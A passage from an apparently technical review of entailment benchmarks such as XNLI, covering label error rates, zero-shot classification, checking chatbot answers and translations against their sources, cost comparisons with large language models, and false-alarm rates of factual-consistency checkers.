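where $b_j$ depends on the pair, $r_i$ on the annotator and $s_t$ on the round of annotation.

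They fitted it with two definitions of an error. Under one, an error is any departure from the consensus, and a typical annotator errs on 18% of typical pairs. The rate is 32% for pairs one standard deviation harder and about 10% for pairs one standard deviation easier. Annotators differ less than pairs do, with error rates from 14% to 23% within one standard deviation of the typical annotator. This partly follows from the definition, because somebody has to depart from the consensus on every contested pair.

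The pattern reverses when an error is defined as a label whose explanation the annotator later rejected. The error rate then barely differs between pairs, but it ranges from about 2% for a careful or confident annotator to 21% for a careless or unsure one. This version of the analysis leaves out the round of annotation, and the estimates are rough because there were only four annotators.

The paper also reports that, under the first definition, the odds of a wrong label are about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs. The probability rises from about 6% to 35%, or roughly sixfold. Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous pairs from the annotators' own labels, so the link is partly circular. Under the second definition, annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous pairs, apparently standing by their readings even when other annotators disagreed.

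### What remains unknown for XNLI

For XNLI, even the English error rate is uncertain. The 9.5% mismatch comes from only 200 pairs, so its margin of error is about 4 points, and it includes defensible disagreements and the new annotators' own mistakes as well as wrong labels. Translation adds errors in each of the other fourteen languages, and the checks in French, Hindi and Urdu show that the number of these errors differs greatly between languages. Five votes per English pair give only a rough estimate of how readers' labels are split, and they do not show how readers of the translations would label the same pairs.

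It is also unknown how often any particular model repeats XNLI's wrong labels. A random sample of 200 pairs would be too small to establish this, because at a 10% error rate only about 20 of them would be mislabelled. To compare two models, researchers could relabel only the pairs on which the models give different answers, since every other pair adds equally to both scores whatever its label. If the models differ on a tenth of the English test, researchers would need to check 501 pairs instead of 5,010.

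## Entailment models at work in other tasks

Developers use entailment models for other tasks, such as sorting documents by topic or checking a chatbot's answer against its source. A developer who picks a model for one of these tasks by its XNLI or MultiNLI accuracy assumes that a model with a higher score will also do better at that task.

### Sorting texts without labelled examples

To classify a document without training examples, a developer turns each topic into a sentence and has the model predict whether the document entails it. Suppose a Spanish newspaper sorts articles into politics, economics and sport, and one article reads "El Parlamento aprobó ayer los presupuestos" ("Parliament approved the budget yesterday"). The article is the premise. The hypotheses are "Este texto trata de política" ("This text is about politics") and the same sentence with "economía" and "deporte". The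 model processes the three pairs separately, and the program keeps only the entailment output of each, say 2.1, 1.6 and -3.0. Politics has the highest output, so the program assigns the article to politics. If articles can have several topics, the program can accept every topic whose entailment probability is above a threshold.

Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, tested this method on English Yahoo questions on ten topics, texts expressing emotions, and reports of needs and problems in a crisis, such as a lack of shelter. They fine-tuned BERT separately on three entailment sets: MultiNLI, the small RTE set, and FEVER, which pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia. The last row below is from *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, in which Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021) ran BERT on the same tests without entailment training. Topic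 scores are accuracies and the others are weighted F1.

| Method | Topics | Emotions | Crisis reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 10.0 | 5.9 | 11.0 |
| Similarity of word vectors | 35.7 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| BERT trained on Wikipedia categories | 52.1 | 21.2 | 27.7 |
| BERT trained on MultiNLI | 37.9 | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| BERT trained on FEVER | 40.1 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| BERT trained on RTE | 43.8 | 12.6 | 37.2 |
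| BERT without entailment training | 50.6 | 16.5 | 25.8 |

Yin and colleagues saw great promise in entailment models that did reasonably well on tasks they were not trained for. But the model trained on MultiNLI, by far the largest of the three training sets, did worst on topics and crisis reports. The wording of the hypotheses mattered about as much as the training data. The scores above come from trying both a label's name and its dictionary definition. With the name alone, the MultiNLI model's topic accuracy was 43.4%.

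BERT can do this without entailment training because its pre-training included judging whether one passage follows another. Ma and colleagues suggest that this task taught it to recognise when two texts share a topic, and that fine-tuning on entailment may weaken that ability. XLM-R's pre-training did not include the task, so its users do not have this alternative.

### When a higher score predicts better classification

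Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI five times with different seeds and settings. The five models scored between 90.0% and 90.8% on MultiNLI's development pairs, presumably with only two labels. Their scores varied much more on the Yahoo topics, from 26.9% to 50.2%, and on four categories of news, from 50.0% to 77.7%, which a developer could not have foreseen by comparing their entailment scores.

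Choosing the checkpoint by its accuracy on labelled texts from the target collection narrowed the Yahoo range to between 44.2% and 51.7%. Those texts covered different topics from those in the test, but this approach still requires the kind of labelled data the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

The researchers suspected that the models relied on spurious word patterns, so they shuffled the words of each input. The MultiNLI model's accuracy rose slightly on both topic sets and fell by 6.4 points on film-review sentiment. The topic results are weaker evidence of a fault than they would be for entailment, because a text that mentions goalkeepers and penalties is about sport in any order. More worryingly, shuffling changed 45% of the model's Yahoo answers while leaving its accuracy about the same, so the scores for the top labels must have been close in many of those cases.

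Training methods that discourage the word-overlap shortcut did not help much either. Three of them raised accuracy on HANS from 53% to between 64% and 67%, but all three lowered it on both topic sets. Scores rose on sentiment and on crisis reports, though the crisis report scores stayed very low.

Entailment scores look more useful in a larger comparison. In *BTZSC*, Aarab (2026) tested 38 models on 22 English data sets covering topics, sentiment, emotions and users' intentions. Among encoders fine-tuned for entailment, those with better entailment scores also classified better, and the relationship was almost linear. This is compatible with the five BERT runs, because Aarab's encoders differed in design, size and training data, and averaging over 22 data sets removes much of the luck in any one of them. An entailment score can probably separate a weak encoder from a strong one, but it cannot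 separate two that score within a point of each other.

The relationship between entailment and classification scores also depends on the type of model. Aarab found no relationship among embedding models, which turn the text and each label into vectors separately and pick the nearest label. The best embedding model had a macro-F1 of 0.62, slightly above the best entailment encoder's 0.60. A 12-billion-parameter language model reached 0.67. An 8-billion-parameter reranker, a model trained to judge how relevant a document is to a search, had the highest score, 0.72. Several rerankers classified well with only moderate entailment scores.

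### Checking a text against its source

To check a summary or a chatbot's answer, a program splits it into claims and makes each claim a hypothesis, with the source as the premise. Here is an invented German example. The source reads "Am Montag eröffnete die Stadt die neue Brücke. Der Bau kostete 12 Millionen Euro und dauerte drei Jahre." (On Monday the city opened the new bridge. Construction cost 12 million euros and took three years.)

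| Claim in the summary | Meaning | Entailment probability |
|---|---|---|
| Die Brücke wurde am Montag eröffnet. | The bridge opened on Monday. | 0.98 |
| Der Bau dauerte drei Jahre. | Construction took three years. | 0.95 |
| Der Bau kostete 21 Millionen Euro. | Construction cost 21 million euros. | 0.06 |
| Die Brücke entlastet die Innenstadt. | The bridge relieves the city centre. | 0.30 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the program flags the last two claims. One contradicts the source and the other goes beyond it, but most checkers treat both as unsupported. To give a single verdict on the summary, the program has to combine the four numbers. The summary would pass if the program used their average (0.57) but fail if it used their minimum (0.06).

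*TRUE* (2022) compares twelve automatic checkers on eleven English data sets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact verification. A large model fine-tuned on ANLI had an average ROC AUC of 81.5, compared with 63.8 for simple word overlap. Its ROC AUC ranged from 72.7 on one dialogue set to 93.2 on FEVER. Averaging its scores with those of two other checkers, one of which generates questions about the text and compares the answers, raised the overall figure to 86.0.

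The three best checkers all missed small errors in otherwise accurate sentences, such as calling "philately" a French word when the source describes it as the English version of one. They also flagged personal remarks in dialogue, such as "I've never heard of stamps", which no source could support. Of 80 examples that all three got wrong, 35 were mislabelled, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100.

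Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, extended the method to 45 languages. They fine-tuned mT5, a large multilingual model, on ANLI and XNLI's development pairs. The fine-tuned model scored 90.0% on XNLI with two labels and 82.4 on the English data sets in *TRUE*. They used it to filter the training data for a summariser of BBC news and kept only the summaries it classified as entailed, an average of 41%.

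With the filter, the share of new summaries that human raters found fully supported by the article rose from 44% to 52%. But the entailment model classified 76% of the filtered system's summaries as supported, partly because the same model was used to select both the training data and the checkpoint. Training on a random selection of the same size also raised the share the model classified as supported, from 64% to 70%, so a good part of that increase had nothing to do with the filter.

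The entailment model was 90% accurate on XNLI, but its scores for individual news summaries correlated fairly weakly with the raters' judgements, at 0.36. A version of mT5 trained on some of those judgements reached 0.57.

### Accuracy and cost compared with large language models

Much recent work on checking uses LLM-AggreFact, a collection of English claims and sources introduced in *MiniCheck* (2024). The paper describes a checker with 770 million parameters, trained on synthetic errors written by GPT-4, that matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. LLM-AggreFact uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches.

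*HalluGuard* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 75.9% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) puts the best published average at about 79.5% as of November 2026, and its own system matches that by combining three models. The best single model has 27 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as a base-sized encoder. Larger models have clearly improved at this task, but much more slowly than at others over the same period. Wrong labels in the test data may be holding the scores down.

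Results in other languages are less complete. *Lost in Speech* (2026) reports F1 between 0.52 and 0.89 for fine-tuned encoders detecting unsupported content in three languages. mDeBERTa was the most consistent across them. For classification, *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that prompted language models often matched or beat encoders fine-tuned on the task, and did about as well in South Slavic languages as in English. The paper still recommends encoders for labelling large collections.

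Entailment models are used in other tasks mainly because they are fast. In a study of English Reddit posts, *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), an entailment model took 0.05 seconds per post and Llama-3-70B took up to 42.42 seconds. Processed one at a time, a million posts would take the entailment model about 14 hours and Llama-3-70B up to 491 days.

This advantage shrinks as the number of labels grows, because the entailment method needs a separate pass for each label. One of Aarab's data sets has 77 kinds of banking request, so each message needs 77 passes. *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models* (2025) describes the same problem for a related method. If a graphics processor can hold *m* pairs at once and there are *n* labels, it can classify only *m/n* texts at a time. Even so, mDeBERTa was faster in the paper's simulation than language models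 with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. An embedding model avoids the problem by computing each label's vector once.

Developers can also combine an entailment model with a language model. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the entailment model decides the claims it is more than 99% confident about and the language model decides the rest. On 659 FEVER claims, the entailment model decided 261 and was right on 98.5% of them, so the pipeline made about 40% fewer calls to the language model and was slightly more accurate than the language model alone. The high threshold was necessary because the entailment model was right only about 68% of the time when its confidence was between 90% and 95%.

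### Screening translated test items

An entailment model can also be used to screen for translation errors like those found in XNLI's Urdu and Hindi portions. A faithful translation should entail the original and be entailed by it. In *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*, Wang and Hu (2026) devised a test of such screens that needs no speakers of the target language. They reversed the meaning of short premises from ACCORD, an English set of commonsense problems, by adding or removing "not", then machine-translated both versions of each premise separately. If the two translations are identical, at least one must be wrong, so a screen that accepts both has made a mistake.

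One translation system gave both sentences the same Swahili translation in 113 of 710 pairs. Wang and Hu translated these back into English and compared them with the originals using an mDeBERTa model fine-tuned on MultiNLI and XNLI. This screen accepted both translations in only 3 of the 113 cases. LaBSE, an encoder that compares sentences across languages by the similarity of their vectors, accepted both in 78. Both screens used thresholds set to accept at least 90 of 100 human translations. The result makes sense because changing "does" to "does not" keeps a sentence's topic but reverses what it entails.

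Comparing the Swahili directly with the English, without translating back, accepted both in none of the 113 cases, but a screen that rejected everything would get the same result. In a related test on 24 complete Swahili items, the direct comparison accepted one and the comparison by back-translation accepted 14. No native speaker judged the translations, so nobody knows how many should have passed.

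A separate check tested whether the screens ranked human translations of entailed hypotheses above translations of contradictory ones. The direct comparison had an AUC of 0.99 in Swahili but 0.60 in Yoruba, which the model's XNLI training did not include. Wang and Hu caution that the format of this task may favour the XNLI-tuned model, because the sentences come from XNLI and its extension to African languages. The check also did not predict the earlier result, since LaBSE scored 0.98 in Swahili, almost the same as the entailment model, yet accepted far more of the identical translations.

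Even good Yoruba translations scored so low after back-translation that, for one translation system, the threshold had to be below 0.001 to accept 90 of 100 of them. That system often produced the same repeated string for different sentences, which gave 309 pairs of identical translations. The entailment screen accepted both translations in all 309 pairs, while LaBSE accepted both in one pair.

### Why scores do not carry over

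An XNLI pair has about 25 to 40 words, while a news article has hundreds. In *TRUE*, the three best checkers all did worse when the source was longer than 200 tokens, although two still had an AUC above 82.5 on sources longer than 500 tokens. Splitting the source into sentences shortens the premises but can separate facts that a claim combines. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) re-evaluated five recent checkers and found that they often disagreed. The checkers were biased against heavily paraphrased text and against text that draws on distant parts of the source. One would expect the first bias from a model that relies on word overlap.

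Unfamiliar subject matter makes a model's confidence less reliable. Among judgements that passed a 0.99 confidence threshold, the entailment model in the two-stage pipeline was right on 98.5% for FEVER but only 90.1% for scientific claims, so the share of errors was more than six times as high. On LLM-AggreFact, the best single model scores 89.0% on one set of long-form answers and 60.4% on answers to experts' questions. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) cites differences in subject and style as a reason models trained on standard entailment sets may not suit the evaluation of generated text.

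Language can also distort results. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) uses a small mmBERT to mark unsupported tokens in chatbots' answers, and finds higher rates in Danish and especially Icelandic than in English and German. But the tokenizer splits words into more pieces in languages with less training text. This gives the checker more chances to mark something, so some of the difference may come from the checker.

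None of these comparisons isolates a single cause. Aharoni and colleagues' raters judged longer texts than XNLI's, in more languages and against a stricter standard, and the 0.5 threshold had not been tuned for those texts. *TRUE* measured the effect of length on pooled data sets, in which long sources probably belong mostly to summaries and short ones to other tasks. Researchers could isolate that effect by shortening only the source and keeping the claims and labels the same. The five BERT runs are better evidence on the narrower point, because Ma and colleagues varied only the training and kept the classification tasks and texts the same.

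### Rare errors and false alarms

Two-thirds of XNLI's pairs are not entailments, and the share of unsupported texts in the *TRUE* data sets ranges from 18% to 90%. In a good chatbot's answers, unsupported claims may be much rarer, which changes what an alarm means. Suppose a checker catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. If 5% of claims are unsupported, then 1,000 claims include 50 unsupported ones, and the checker catches 45. It also flags 95 of the 950 supported claims. Only 45 of its 140 alarms, or 32%, are right. In general, if a share $u$ of claims are unsupported, the checker catches a share $c$ of them and it flags a share $f$ of the supported ones, the share of alarms that are right is

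$$\frac{cu}{cu + f(1-u)} .$$

On a test set with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, 90% of the same checker's alarms would be right. Its accuracy is 90% in both settings, so accuracy does not show this difference. A program that never raised an alarm would score higher on the 1,000 claims, at 95%. The checker is still useful, since only 5 of the 860 claims it lets through are unsupported.

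Real checkers are less accurate than this one. Two commercial models that Hobbs and Hinson tested accept about 89% of supported claims and catch about 67% of unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson also cite October 2026 figures from the company Vectara, in which the newest models from four large developers hallucinated at rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising documents. If those were the shares of unsupported claims, 30% to 59% of the claims the checkers flagged would actually be unsupported. Vectara's rates probably count summaries that contain an error, in which case the share of unsupported claims would be lower and a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

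Developers can reduce false alarms by changing the threshold, but the checker then misses more errors. Suppose a different threshold makes the first checker catch 70% of unsupported claims and flag 2% of supported ones. On the same 1,000 claims, it raises 19 false alarms instead of 95 and misses 15 errors instead of 5. Avoiding 76 false alarms while missing 10 more errors is worthwhile only if a missed error does less than 7.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. A hospital and a film-review site would probably choose different thresholds, and neither could work out the right one from an XNLI score.
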